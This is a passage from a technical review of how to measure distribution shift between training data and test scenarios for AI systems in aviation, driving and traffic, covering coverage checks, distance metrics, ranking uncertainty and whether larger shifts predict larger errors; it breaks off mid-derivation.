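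EASA has since started to turn its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a generic framework that a second proposal will apply to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September.

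In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for a ten-week consultation. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules and knowledge, and more advanced automation. In September EASA presented both documents and the MLEAP research to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026).

### The scenario representativeness metric

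In 2022, de Gelder and colleagues tried to capture both properties in one number, the *scenario representativeness metric*. They objected that an earlier project had compared vehicle speeds and the gaps between vehicles separately, ignoring the relation between the two. Their metric is the Wasserstein distance W between sets of whole scenarios, plus a penalty for copying the recorded data:

score = W(G, H) + β [W(G, H) − W(G, T)].

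Here G is the set of generated scenarios, T the recorded scenarios used to build the generator, and H the recorded scenarios held back for testing. A lower score is better. A good generator should produce scenarios that are about equally far from T and H, since both come from the same traffic. If G is an exact copy of T, W(G, T) is zero and the score with β = 0.25 is 1.25 times W(G, H).

The data came from 63 hours of driving, mostly on motorways, by 20 drivers using the same car on a fixed route. They contained 1,150 scenarios in which the vehicle ahead braked and 289 in which another vehicle cut in. The researchers used 80% of each set to build the generators, repeated the random split 200 times and reported the median score.

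| Generator | Braking | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Joint KDE | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Separate KDE for each variable | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Joint normal distribution | 1.00 | 1.33 |

All three generators in the table use a few variables that combine the original measurements. For braking, the joint KDE scored better than reusing the recorded scenarios, which scored 0.97, but the version that ignored dependence between the variables did not. For cut-ins, ignoring dependence slightly improved the score. Generators with hand-chosen parameters, such as an assumed smooth speed curve, did much worse, scoring at least 2.31 for braking and 1.67 for cut-ins.

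To choose β, De Gelder and colleagues needed a case where the true distribution was known, so they treated a fitted KDE as the truth. They drew artificial "recorded" data from it and compared each generator's score with its distance from 10,000 further draws. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.974 for braking and 0.824 for cut-ins. With it, the correlation peaked at 0.992 for braking, with β near 0.21, and at 0.987 for cut-ins, with β near 0.27, so they chose 0.25. The correlations come from only seven generators, six of them KDEs, so the best penalty could differ for other methods. The researchers say they do not know why 0.25 works and that it may depend on the sample sizes.

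Generating more varied scenarios improves the score only to the extent that the recorded data contain the same variety. If nobody braked hard in those 63 hours, the held-back scenarios contain no emergency braking either, and a generator that never produces it scores no worse. W is also an average, so leaving out a rare kind of scenario raises the score only slightly.

In their 2026 road tests, Lu and colleagues compare traffic using a learned description instead of a fixed list of measurements. Two other methods from 2026 deal with the operating domain. One counts the parts of a stated domain that the tests have reached, and the other builds the domain from recorded data.

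### Checking a domain cell by cell

Stefani and colleagues turned EASA's suggestion of counting points in boxes into a procedure. Engineers first group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain. They work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another and exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless. They divide the combinations that are left into cells, making the cells smaller where small changes matter more for safety, and list every cell that no test has reached. They write a specification for a new test for each empty cell and repeat the check until no cells are empty.

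They tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its domain has five variables: the difference in altitude (up to 1,500 feet either way), the vertical speed of each aircraft (up to 3,200 feet per minute either way), the time until the aircraft are closest (up to 60 seconds) and the system's previous advice (nine options). The test data were 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations.

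| Stage | Cells | Cells reached |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 | not counted |
| Without the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice | 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| Without encounters judged harmless | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

Two rules produced the last reduction. One excludes altitude differences that the aircraft cannot close in the time left. If the other aircraft flies level, the largest difference that can still lead to a near miss after τ seconds is

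h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ) feet,

where 100 feet is the limit for a near miss and 53.3 feet per second is the maximum vertical speed. With ten seconds left, any difference above 633 feet is out of reach. The other rule excludes encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

Nearly two million rows reached only about one cell in thirty, averaging about 300 rows per cell reached. More than two-thirds of those cells were in the part of the domain that the rules then excluded. Low coverage was no surprise, since the simulations had other purposes, but someone who saw only the number of rows would have expected much higher coverage.

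The choice of which cells to exclude is less reliable than the counting. Dropping two variables removed 99.7% of the cells, far more than the physical rules did. Stefani and colleagues dropped the other aircraft's vertical speed because it flew level in their scenarios, although the stated domain allows it to climb and descend. If it does, the altitude gap may close twice as fast, and the full range of altitude differences matters from 13 seconds before the closest point instead of 26. The rule about aircraft moving apart also assumes that they keep doing so, but the system advises the pilot to change vertical speed, and bad advice could make a harmless encounter dangerous.

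A single data point covers a cell, even if the system behaved incorrectly there, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. The procedure also gives every remaining cell equal weight, so engineers can end up spending effort on conditions that rarely occur. They may exclude the least likely combinations only if the certification authority agrees.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

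Counting cells requires a stated domain, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers have no further guidance on how to define one. Christensen and colleagues construct it from data. Each recorded condition xᵢ gets a bump αᵢ(x), which is 1 at xᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine into an *affinity*,

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x)),

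and a condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. Unlike a KDE, the affinity is not a probability density. It always lies between 0 and 1, and one recorded condition is enough to bring it to 1 at that point.

The method bases the width of the bumps on the typical distance between neighbouring records and gives isolated records narrower bumps. For the five original training winds, the bumps have a standard deviation of about 0.77 m/s.

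| Wind (m/s) | Affinity |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the gaps between the training readings are inside the domain, 7 m/s is just outside it, and B's gust is far outside.

Before placing the bumps, the method merges records that differ by less than the recording resolution, so repeated flights in the same conditions do not change the domain's shape. Engineers can also supply conditions known to lie outside the domain, and the method narrows the nearby bumps until the affinity at those points is low enough.

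Christensen and colleagues tested the method on recorded states from the vertical system and a related horizontal one, whose domains they already knew. They set the threshold to exclude at most about 10% of new records of the same kind. They then classified a million validation points for each system, half spread evenly over a slightly enlarged domain and half close to recorded states.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
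|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Validation points inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Points classified as inside that really were (precision) | over 99% | over 99% |
| Points really inside that the method classified as inside (recall) | 59.2% | 46.1% |

Recall is more informative here than precision, which should be high for a region that closely follows recorded states inside the known domain. For the vertical system, the threshold accepts about 90% of new records but only 59% of the validation points inside the known domain, because the recordings do not cover large parts of it. The records are therefore useful for predicting what similar recordings will contain, but poor evidence of how far the domain extends. Half of the validation points were close to recorded states, so the method probably recovers less than 59% of the domain's volume.

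The method's main advantage over simple boundaries is that it can leave holes in the domain. A common way to describe a domain is the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. When the researchers excluded part of the vertical system's domain, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the excluded part. The method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given examples of excluded conditions. It had less of an advantage over other density and distance methods. In a comparison on artificial two-dimensional domains that included KDE and nearest-neighbour distance, it ranked points inside the domain above points outside almost as well as the best method.

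The boundary becomes very sensitive to the bump width as the number of features grows. In a sparse artificial domain with five features and a threshold of 0.5, the standard width gave a region whose overlap with the true one was at most 0.029, measured as the volume the two regions share divided by the volume they cover together. Narrower bumps raised the overlap to as much as 0.591. Setting the threshold from held-out records controls how many familiar conditions the method rejects, but does not ensure that the region is the right size.

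Training data always cover a domain derived from them, so comparing the two does not test coverage. The derived domain is more useful for checking a new scenario or for comparison with a domain written by experts. If the experts' domain includes conditions missing from the data, developers need to collect more data or narrow the specification. Conditions that appear only in the data need a safety review, because under Christensen and colleagues' method any recorded condition counts as part of the domain unless someone has marked it as outside, even if the system was unsafe in it.

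## Ranking test scenarios by deviation from the training data

Checking data against the operating domain shows which conditions are missing, but it does not rank the test scenarios. To decide which to study first, for example when there is time for only ten of fifty, engineers usually score each scenario by its distance from the training data and sort by the score.

### The procedure

1. Choose the features before calculating any distances.
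2. Scale each feature by a statistic of the training data, such as its standard deviation, and use the same scale for every scenario.
3. For each scenario and each feature, calculate the distance between the scenario readings and the training readings.
4. Combine each scenario's distances into one score.
5. Sort the scenarios from the highest score to the lowest.
6. Resample the recordings to find out how much of the order could be due to chance.

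Each of the first four steps involves a choice that can reorder the list. A feature left out of the comparison cannot affect the score. Tonguz and Taschin order traffic scenarios by the share of vehicles in each of eight groups of movements through the intersection, and leave out the total number of vehicles. Their test scenarios with 2,000 and 7,000 vehicles in the same proportions as the training hour both have a distance of zero from it, so they vary the volume separately in their experiments. They call their score the KS distance, but it is the largest difference in any one group's share. This suits groups with no natural order, but if four shares rise by 0.1 and four fall by 0.1, the score is 0.1, the same as if only two shares had changed by that amount.

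Scaling affects the order once there is more than one feature, as with the heavier payloads that ranked above or below scenario C depending on the divisor. *ThreadBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated online discussions, averages W1 over twelve metrics in their original units and describes the result as a summary only, because it mixes scales. The metrics with the largest numbers can dominate such an average. If features are instead scaled by the pooled data of all scenarios, adding a scenario changes the scales and can reverse the order of two others whose data have not changed.

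The choice of distance matters even with a single feature.

| Distance from training | A | B | C | Order, furthest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | C, then A and B tied |
| W1 (m/s) | 1 | 2 | 2 | B and C tied, then A |
| W2 (m/s) | 1 | 4.5 | 2 | B, C, A |
| Cramér–von Mises | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.30 | C, A, B |

The choice of distance affects only the place of scenario B, which has a single violent gust and can rank first or last. C is further from the training data than A by all four distances. Because all four are symmetric, they can also rank a narrow scenario near the top even if the training data cover it completely.

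### Combining fifty features

Suppose the drone logs 50 features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 in training. In a *concentrated* scenario, one feature shifts by 3 standard deviations and the other 49 do not change. In a *diffuse* scenario, every feature shifts by 0.1 standard deviations. When a distribution shifts without changing shape, W1 equals the size of the shift. The mean W1 across features is therefore 3/50 = 0.06 in the concentrated scenario and 0.1 in the diffuse one.

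| Way of combining W1 | Concentrated | Diffuse | Further from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.1 | Diffuse |
| Median | 0 | 0.1 | Diffuse |
| Root mean square | 0.42 | 0.1 | Concentrated |
| Maximum | 3 | 0.1 | Concentrated |
| Mean with 10% of the weight on the shifted feature | 0.3 | 0.1 | Concentrated |
| Joint W1, straight-line distance | 3 | 0.71 | Concentrated |

Averaging the distances over features is common. *F2GAN* (2025), which generates artificial fault data for electricity grids, averages KS, W1 and MMD over features to compare the artificial data with real data. Averaging hides concentrated shifts even more with KS than with W1, because no KS distance exceeds 1, so one feature out of 50 can add at most 0.02 to the average. *Q-SYNTH* (2026), which generates artificial fraud records, uses the median over features. A few odd features have little effect on the median,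 but it also hides any shift that affects fewer than half of the features.

The maximum suits a system that can fail because of one unfamiliar condition, such as a payload far heavier than any in training. It ignores how many features shift, so a scenario in which all 50 features shift by 2.9 would rank below the concentrated one. Reporting both the mean and the maximum, with the name of the feature that has the maximum, takes almost no extra work and shows the developer whether the shift is broad or concentrated.

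Weighting each feature by its importance to the model is a compromise. If the weights wⱼ add up to 1, then

score = Σ wⱼ W1ⱼ,

and the diffuse scenario scores 0.1 whatever the weights. The concentrated scenario scores 3w, where w is the weight of its shifted feature, so it ranks higher as soon as w exceeds 1/30. That is less than twice the average weight of 1/50, so a modest change in the importance estimates can reverse the order. The estimates also have a blind spot. A common method shuffles one feature's values in the training data and measures how much the model's error rises. If nearly every training flight carried 1 kg, shuffling the payloads changes little and payload gets a low weight, even though a 3 kg load might be exactly what the controller can't handle.

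A single joint distance avoids choosing a rule for combining features and also responds to changes in how features depend on one another. But the analyst still has to choose how to measure the distance between two flights. With the straight-line distance, the joint W1 is 3 for the concentrated scenario and 0.1 × √50 = 0.71 for the diffuse one. With the sum of the differences in each feature, the values are 3 and 5, so the order reverses. Sampling error is also large. For independent, normally distributed features, two samples of 2,000 readings from the same distribution would have a straight-line W1 of at least about 7.

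Another option is to count the comparisons that exceed a threshold. In *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, Taschin and Tonguz (2025) count vehicles for each movement in five-minute intervals, and the distance between two scenarios is the number of intervals in which the counts differ by more than a set limit. Their 20 scenarios have 4,000 vehicles each, or about 28 per movement in each interval. By their formula, an interval with 28 vehicles differs from one with 80 but not from one with 79, and an interval with 200 adds no more to the distance than one with 80. Taschin and Tonguz acknowledge that their measure ignores how far a difference exceeds the limit.

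In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) compared six collections of heart ultrasound images. They standardised each feature using all the images together, then took the unweighted mean of W1 over all the features for each pair of collections. They point out that this mean ignores dependence between features. About 70% of the images come from one collection, so its spread largely determines the scale of each feature. The collections range from 200 to 20,060 images, and the mean does not adjust for this difference in size.

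### Short scenarios rise in the list

Distances between samples are never negative, so chance differences add to the distance instead of cancelling out. They add more when there are fewer readings. The table gives typical distances between an unshifted scenario and a very large training set, assuming independent readings and normally distributed features. W1 is in standard deviations.

| Readings in scenario | KS, one feature | W1, one feature | Largest KS among 50 independent features |
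|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.035 |

On average, the 20-reading scenario looks as far from the training data as a long scenario that has really shifted by almost half a standard deviation. Averaging KS over 50 features removes most of the random variation but leaves the mean at 0.19, so the short scenario ranks too high more consistently.

*The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) describes the same problem in political science, where researchers use W1 to compare the opinions of voters and politicians. In simulations with up to three dimensions and between 20 and 2,000 readings per sample, the average distance between samples from the same distribution was always positive and grew with the number of dimensions. Hung suggests that the bias may have inflated an earlier finding that appeared only when researchers compared seven policy issues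 together.

The simplest fix is to draw equally large subsamples. If the shortest scenario has 20 independent readings, the developer draws 20 from each scenario many times and averages the distances. Every scenario then has roughly the same upward bias, but long scenarios lose most of their precision. A real shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives an underlying KS distance of 0.08, which is hard to see on top of a bias of 0.19.

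Hung's remedy keeps all the data. The analyst shuffles the readings as in a permutation test and subtracts the average W1 of the shuffles from the observed W1. If the result is negative, it counts as zero. For the drone scenarios, all 252 divisions of the ten readings give these averages:

| Scenario | Observed W1 (m/s) | Average over all divisions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.22 | 0 |
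| B | 2 | 2.81 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1.21 | 0.79 |

B no longer ties with C and drops to the bottom with A, because B's gust raises the average as well as the observed distance. The excess measures how much further apart the samples are than chance would make them, not how extreme the readings are, so the developer may still want to look at B first.

Hung warns that the excess is not an unbiased estimate of the true distance. Subtracting the baseline corrects too much for large shifts, because chance differences add almost nothing to W1 when one sample lies clearly above the other. For example, a scenario with 20 readings and a true shift of 1 standard deviation has an average observed distance of about 1, while one with 2,000 readings and a true shift of 0.9 averages about 0.9. Subtracting their baselines of 0.28 and 0.029 gives 0.72 and 0.87, which reverses the correct order. If two scenarios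 swap places when the baseline is subtracted, the developer should treat their order as unresolved.

A third remedy compares the scenario's distance from the training data with the distance between random halves of that data. Chung, Lockwood and Caers (2026), in *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion*, used this kind of comparison to check a fast neural network that replaces a slow simulation in surveys of underground conductivity. The network's results differed from those of the full simulation by 0.45 times the distance between two random halves of the same pool of simulated ground models. Hung objects that halves have the wrong sample sizes for judging a smaller group. With 2,000 training readings, the two halves have an average KS distance of 0.039, so an unshifted scenario with 20 readings would appear to be five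 times that distance from the training data. The developer can fix this by setting aside pieces of the training data as long as the scenario and comparing each piece with the rest.

Some scores avoid most of the bias, such as the average distance from each reading to its nearest training reading. This average has the same expected value for 20 readings as for 2,000, although it is less precise for 20. Chung and colleagues used a similar score to rank four regions. They described each simulated ground model by 64 standardised numbers, measured its distance to the nearest training model, and took the median for each region. They also used 125 test cases in every region, so no region had an advantage from its sample size. The distance is measured only from test cases to training data, so it does not penalise a narrow region that the training data cover.

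### P-values give the wrong order

Sorting by p-value pushes long scenarios to the top rather than correcting for sample size. When the training set is very large, a KS distance of 0.3 from 20 independent readings gives a p-value of about 0.05, while a KS distance of 0.03 from 20,000 independent readings gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The second scenario would therefore rank first, although its distance is a tenth as large.

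Barnard (2025) presents *BenchMake*, a method that picks unusual examples from a dataset to make a hard test set, and treats a lower KS p-value as a sign of a greater difference. The method's test sets for Boston house prices and for a property of drug molecules have the same Wasserstein distance from their training sets, 0.0806. Yet the p-value is 0.74 for the house price dataset, which has 506 rows, and 0.0003 for the drug dataset, which has 4,200 molecules. Sample size may not explain the whole gap, because the drug split also has a much larger MMD. Barnard mainly compares splits of the same dataset with the same sizes, where p-values are less misleading.

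*ThreadBench* separates the two jobs. Its tests decide whether a metric passes, and its distances describe how large the difference is.

### How certain the order is

The developer can *bootstrap* the ranking to find out how much of the order could be due to chance. In each round, they draw flights at random with replacement from every scenario and from the training data, recalculate all the scores and sort again. As in a permutation test, the unit must be an independent recording, such as a whole flight, rather than a single reading. All scenarios in a round should be scored against the same resampled training data.

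Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove that the share of bootstrap rounds in which a scenario takes each rank is unreliable when scores are tied or nearly tied. Suppose two scenarios have the same true distance, and chance puts one of them ahead by z standard errors. The bootstrap reproduces this lead, so that scenario stays ahead in a share Φ(z) of rounds, although the correct share is one half. Since z varies like a standard normal variable, Φ(z) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one case out of ten, the same scenario will therefore be ahead in at least 95% of rounds, even though neither is further from the training data. For the same reason, *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) describes simple bootstrap intervals for the ranks of academic journals as too narrow.

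Hall and Miller propose resampling fewer recordings than the data contain, which makes each round noisier and so less likely to preserve a lead that arose by chance. However, the analyst has to choose the resample size, and the method is impractical for a scenario with only a few flights. Bootstrapping also does not remove the upward bias in W1, and smaller resamples increase it. Hung shows that resampling from two samples that already differ by chance reproduces the difference, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a shift.

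Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, a software package for ranking things such as countries by exam results, work with the differences between scores instead. They calculate confidence intervals for all the pairwise differences, wide enough that all of them are correct at once with 95% probability. With p scenarios, the possible ranks of a scenario then run from

1 + (number of scenarios clearly further away) to p − (number of scenarios clearly closer).

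When scenarios are almost equally far from the training data, the range of ranks each could hold widens, so the ranking doesn't look more certain than it is. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), which ranks political parties by their support in polls, finds that intervals built from bootstrapped differences remain valid in large samples with any number of ties. The version in *csranks* requires scores that are approximately normally distributed. Estimates of W1 are not approximately normal when the true distance is close to zero, so ranks are less reliable at the bottom of the list, where scenarios are closest to the training data, than at the top.

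For example, in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) ranked four computer models of how guppies swim. For each model, they trained a robotic fish in simulation to lead a simulated guppy to one goal after another, then ran the robot with live guppies. They scored each model by W1 between the numbers of goals reached in simulated and real trials, so a higher score means a less realistic model.

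| Model of the guppy | W1 in goals (95% interval) | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 51.3 (44.5 to 56.6) | 1 |
| Rules based on distance zones | 34.9 (31.3 to 37.9) | 2 or 3 |
| Rules based on social forces | 29.9 (21.2 to 38.6) | 2 or 3 |
| Neural network trained on real guppies | 7.8 (5.3 to 11.0) | 4 |

The intervals come from Hocke and colleagues. The possible ranks assume that each interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and they allow for six pairwise comparisons. This is only a rough approximation with so few trials. The two rule-based models differ by 5 goals with a standard error of nearly 5, so the data do not show which is less realistic. Every other pair differs clearly.

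Hocke and colleagues dealt with several of the problems above. They used equal samples of 18 simulated and 18 real trials for every model, and they resampled whole trials. They also compared nine measurements taken 25 times a second, such as the guppy's speed and its distance from the robot. Successive values are strongly related, so they did not pool them. They calculated W1 between every simulated trial and every real one, took the median of the 324 distances, and again resampled whole trials to get an interval. Even a perfect model would have a median above zero, because individual guppies behave differently. The median distance between pairs of real trials would be a natural reference.

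To combine the nine measurements, they ranked the models on each one and averaged the ranks. The averages were 3.56, 3.11, 2.11 and 1.22, in the same order as the table. Averaging ranks avoids the problem of different units, but a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. In the separate rankings, the model that always follows the robot did well on changes in the distance between fish and robot, but only by coincidence, because its robot swam quickly to the goal and waited there.

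### Tiers

When the possible ranks of neighbouring scenarios overlap, the data do not support a strict ranking, and it is better to report tiers. The fish models form three tiers: the follower, the two rule-based models, and the neural network. If a middle scenario is indistinguishable from both neighbours but the neighbours clearly differ from each other, the scenarios cannot be divided cleanly into tiers, and the developer should report each scenario's range of possible ranks instead.

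Tiers are also appropriate when the order depends on a choice the developer cannot justify, such as using the mean rather than the maximum. The top tier contains the scenarios that rank near the top under every reasonable choice. Scenarios whose rank changes need a note on which choice changes it.

If a developer only has time to study ten scenarios and doesn't need a complete ranking, *csranks* can also calculate a set that contains all ten of the furthest scenarios with 95% confidence. The set usually has more than ten members, and if it has forty out of fifty, it barely narrows the choice. Scenarios in the set don't necessarily have larger errors.

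## Whether a larger deviation means a larger error

Developers rank scenarios by distance from the training data mostly because they expect the model to do worst in the most distant ones. Theory supports only a weak version of this expectation, and some experiments support it while others contradict it.

### Two ceilings on the change in error

As before, ℓ(x) is the model's typical error in condition x. In a pure covariate shift, ℓ does not change, so the average error changes only because the conditions occur with different frequencies in the scenario than in the training data.

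Suppose ℓ never changes by more than L for each unit of the feature. L is called the *Lipschitz constant* of the loss. In the transport plan that defines W1, moving a share of the mass from x to y changes its error by at most L|x − y|. Adding this up over the whole plan gives

|change in average error| ≤ L × W1.

For a single feature there is a similar result for the KS distance. Integration by parts gives

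change in average error = ∫ (F(x) − G(x)) ℓ′(x) dx,

where F and G are the training and scenario distribution functions. The gap between them never exceeds D, so

|change in average error| ≤ D × V, with V = ∫ |ℓ′(x)| dx.

V is the *total variation* of the loss, which is the sum of the sizes of all its rises and falls. It describes the loss curve and is not the total variation distance between two distributions.

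Suppose the drone misses its landing pad by 0.2 m in winds up to 6 m/s, and by another 0.13 m for each 1 m/s above that. At 16 m/s it misses by 1.5 m. L is then 0.13 m per m/s, and V is 1.3 m over the range from 2 to 16 m/s.

| Scenario | Ceiling from W1 (m) | Ceiling from KS (m) | Actual rise in average miss (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.078 |

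B reaches both ceilings because all of its difference from the training data lies where the error rises fastest. C has the same W1 as B and twice the KS distance, but its average miss rises less than a third as much because most of its extra wind is in a range the drone handles well.

Neither ceiling indicates whether the average miss rises or falls. A scenario 2 m/s calmer than training would have the same W1 and KS distances as C, but if the miss rose steadily with wind speed, its average miss would be smaller than in training.

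The developer also rarely knows L or V. Finding out how fast the error rises between 6 and 16 m/s requires test flights in that range, and those flights would measure the error directly. If the drone loses control abruptly at 12 m/s, no finite L exists and the W1 ceiling no longer applies, but the KS ceiling still does because the jump adds only its own height to V.

Both ceilings also fail if the relation between inputs and outputs changes, as it does with new propellers.

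### No ceiling from separate features

With several features, the first ceiling holds for the joint W1 but not for distances calculated one feature at a time. In the earlier example, wind and payload each followed a standard normal distribution, and their correlation changed from +0.9 to −0.9. If the drone's error is |wind − payload|, its average rises from 0.36 to 1.56. The distances between the marginals are all zero, so a ceiling proportional to them would also be zero, which is below the actual rise.

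The one exception is when the error is a sum of contributions, one from each feature. The change in mean error is then at most Σ Lⱼ W1ⱼ, where Lⱼ is the Lipschitz constant for feature j and W1ⱼ is its Wasserstein distance. A developer who uses the separate distances as a guide to error in effect assumes that features don't interact in their influence on the error, which is doubtful for a drone carrying an unusual load in a strong wind.

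Separate distances may still correlate with error in practice, even without a guarantee.

### A traffic-light controller that got worse

Tonguz and Taschin make the most direct claim that a larger deviation means a larger error. They tested their traffic-light controller on the hour it had trained on and on three later hours. They measured the share of vehicles that crossed the intersection within the hour and the average travel time, counted from each vehicle's scheduled departure and including any wait to enter the road.

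| Hour | Distance from training | Share of vehicles through | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 a.m. (training) | 0 | 98% | 74 |
| 9–10 a.m. | 0.032 | 89% | 221 |
| 2–3 p.m. | 0.067 | 70% | 315 |
| 5–6 p.m. | 0.069 | 66% | 635 |

Travel time rises with distributional distance, but the three later hours would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The last two hours have almost the same distance, yet travel time doubles between them. The hours also differ in the number of vehicles, so the effects of traffic mix and volume are confounded in the real data.

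To separate the effects of volume and mix, Tonguz and Taschin built artificial scenarios from the training hour. In one set they kept the volume fixed and changed the mix, and the controller did worse as the distance grew. This is their best evidence that a larger distance means a larger error, because volume can't have caused the decline. In another set they kept the mix fixed and varied the volume from 2,000 to 7,000 vehicles. The controller did best near 4,000, close to the training volume, and worse at lower and higher volumes. Lighter traffic should be easier, so the drop at low volumes probably comes from unfamiliar conditions. However, the distance stays at zero throughout this set because it ignores volume.

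A third experiment combined seven mixes with 13 volumes between 4,000 and 7,000, for 91 scenarios. On average, each 0.02 increase in the distance raised travel time by 42% and reduced the share of vehicles getting through by 3.7%. Adding 500 vehicles raised travel time by 76% and reduced the share by 4.3%. Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could stop using the controller at a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles.

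That threshold is uncertain. The paper describes the relation as linear, but a linear rise of 42% per 0.02 predicts travel times of 124, 179 and 182 seconds for the three later hours, while the observed times were 221, 315 and 635 seconds. The paper also estimates that about 600 extra vehicles would be enough to double travel time between the last two hours.

The range of distances is also unclear. The description of the 91 scenarios gives distances from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, so 0.02 would be a fifth of a step. A linear loss of 3.7 percentage points per 0.02 would mean that no vehicles get through at 0.6. An appendix plots distances for the same experiments only up to 0.12, which would fit seven mixes spaced 0.02 apart.

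The KS ceiling does not apply to these results, because the distance compares single shares of the traffic and not cumulative ones.

The ceilings also assume that the error in each condition stays the same however common the condition is, which isn't true of traffic. At an intersection, the delay for a left-turning car depends on how many other cars are turning left. If most drivers want the same movement, queues will form under any controller. Tonguz and Taschin do not report how a controller trained on the shifted mix would have done, so some of the extra travel time may be due to the traffic being harder to manage rather than unfamiliar to the controller. All the results come from one intersection.

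### Forecasters that mostly got better

The clearest evidence against using distance as a guide to error also comes from traffic data. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested two forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Both are *foundation models*, which learn from a large collection of time series and then forecast new ones without further training. The data came from 1,248 road sensors in three datasets, two of vehicle speeds (Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area) and one of vehicle counts (San Diego).

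Within each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group of sensors elsewhere. For each comparison, they calculated W1 between the two sets of raw readings and the change in the models' mean absolute error.

| Dataset | New condition | W1 | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (mph) | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
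| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area (mph) | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego (vehicles per 15 min) | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

In seven of the nine settings, both models did better in the new condition. San Diego weekends had the lowest W1 in their dataset, yet Chronos-2's error rose by 29%. To compare datasets with different units, Bishi and colleagues divided each W1 by the largest in its dataset. They then calculated the rank correlation between the scaled W1 and the change in error, averaged over the two models. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the correlation was −0.47 (p = 0.20). The correlations for the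 KS distance and the difference in means were also negative, at −0.25 and −0.41.

A p-value of 0.20 is weak evidence that larger distances go with smaller errors. With nine settings, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.9 to 0.3, so a strong positive relation is unlikely but a weak one is possible.

The rank correlation is negative because of the three off-peak settings, which each have the largest W1 in their dataset but a much lower error. Off-peak traffic is easier to forecast. Every model in the study, including a plain historical average, had a lower error off-peak than over the whole test period. Among the other six settings, the rank correlation is about 0.14. To account for the difference in difficulty, Bishi and colleagues measured how much of its advantage over the historical average each model lost. The correlation then rose to 0.02, which indicates essentially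 no relation, although nine settings are too few to rule out a moderate one.

Whether a shift increases error also depends on how error is measured. Off-peak in San Diego, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by 34%, but its error relative to the low traffic counts rose by 63%. Whether that shift is harmful depends on what the forecasts are for.

San Diego weekends were not inherently hard to predict. The historical average and three models trained on San Diego data that included weekends all did better on weekends than over the whole test period. To find the cause, Bishi and colleagues trained one of those models separately on two subsets of equal size. Its average weekend error was 29.3 vehicles after training on weekdays only and 15.4 after training on a random mixture of all days. The lack of weekends in the training data caused the difference, and there was little sign of it in the raw counts.

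Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. One likely reason is that the models forecast San Diego traffic from the previous 128 hours, which for a Saturday fall almost entirely on weekdays.

### Why some models ignore changes of level

Bishi and colleagues explain part of the mismatch with a short proof. Both forecasters standardise each window of recent readings before using it. They subtract the window's mean m(x), divide by its standard deviation s(x), forecast on that scale and convert back:

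f(x) = s(x) g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x).

Here x is the window of readings and g is whatever the network does in between. Suppose every reading is multiplied by a positive number a and increased by b. The mean becomes a m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a s(x). The standardised window is then

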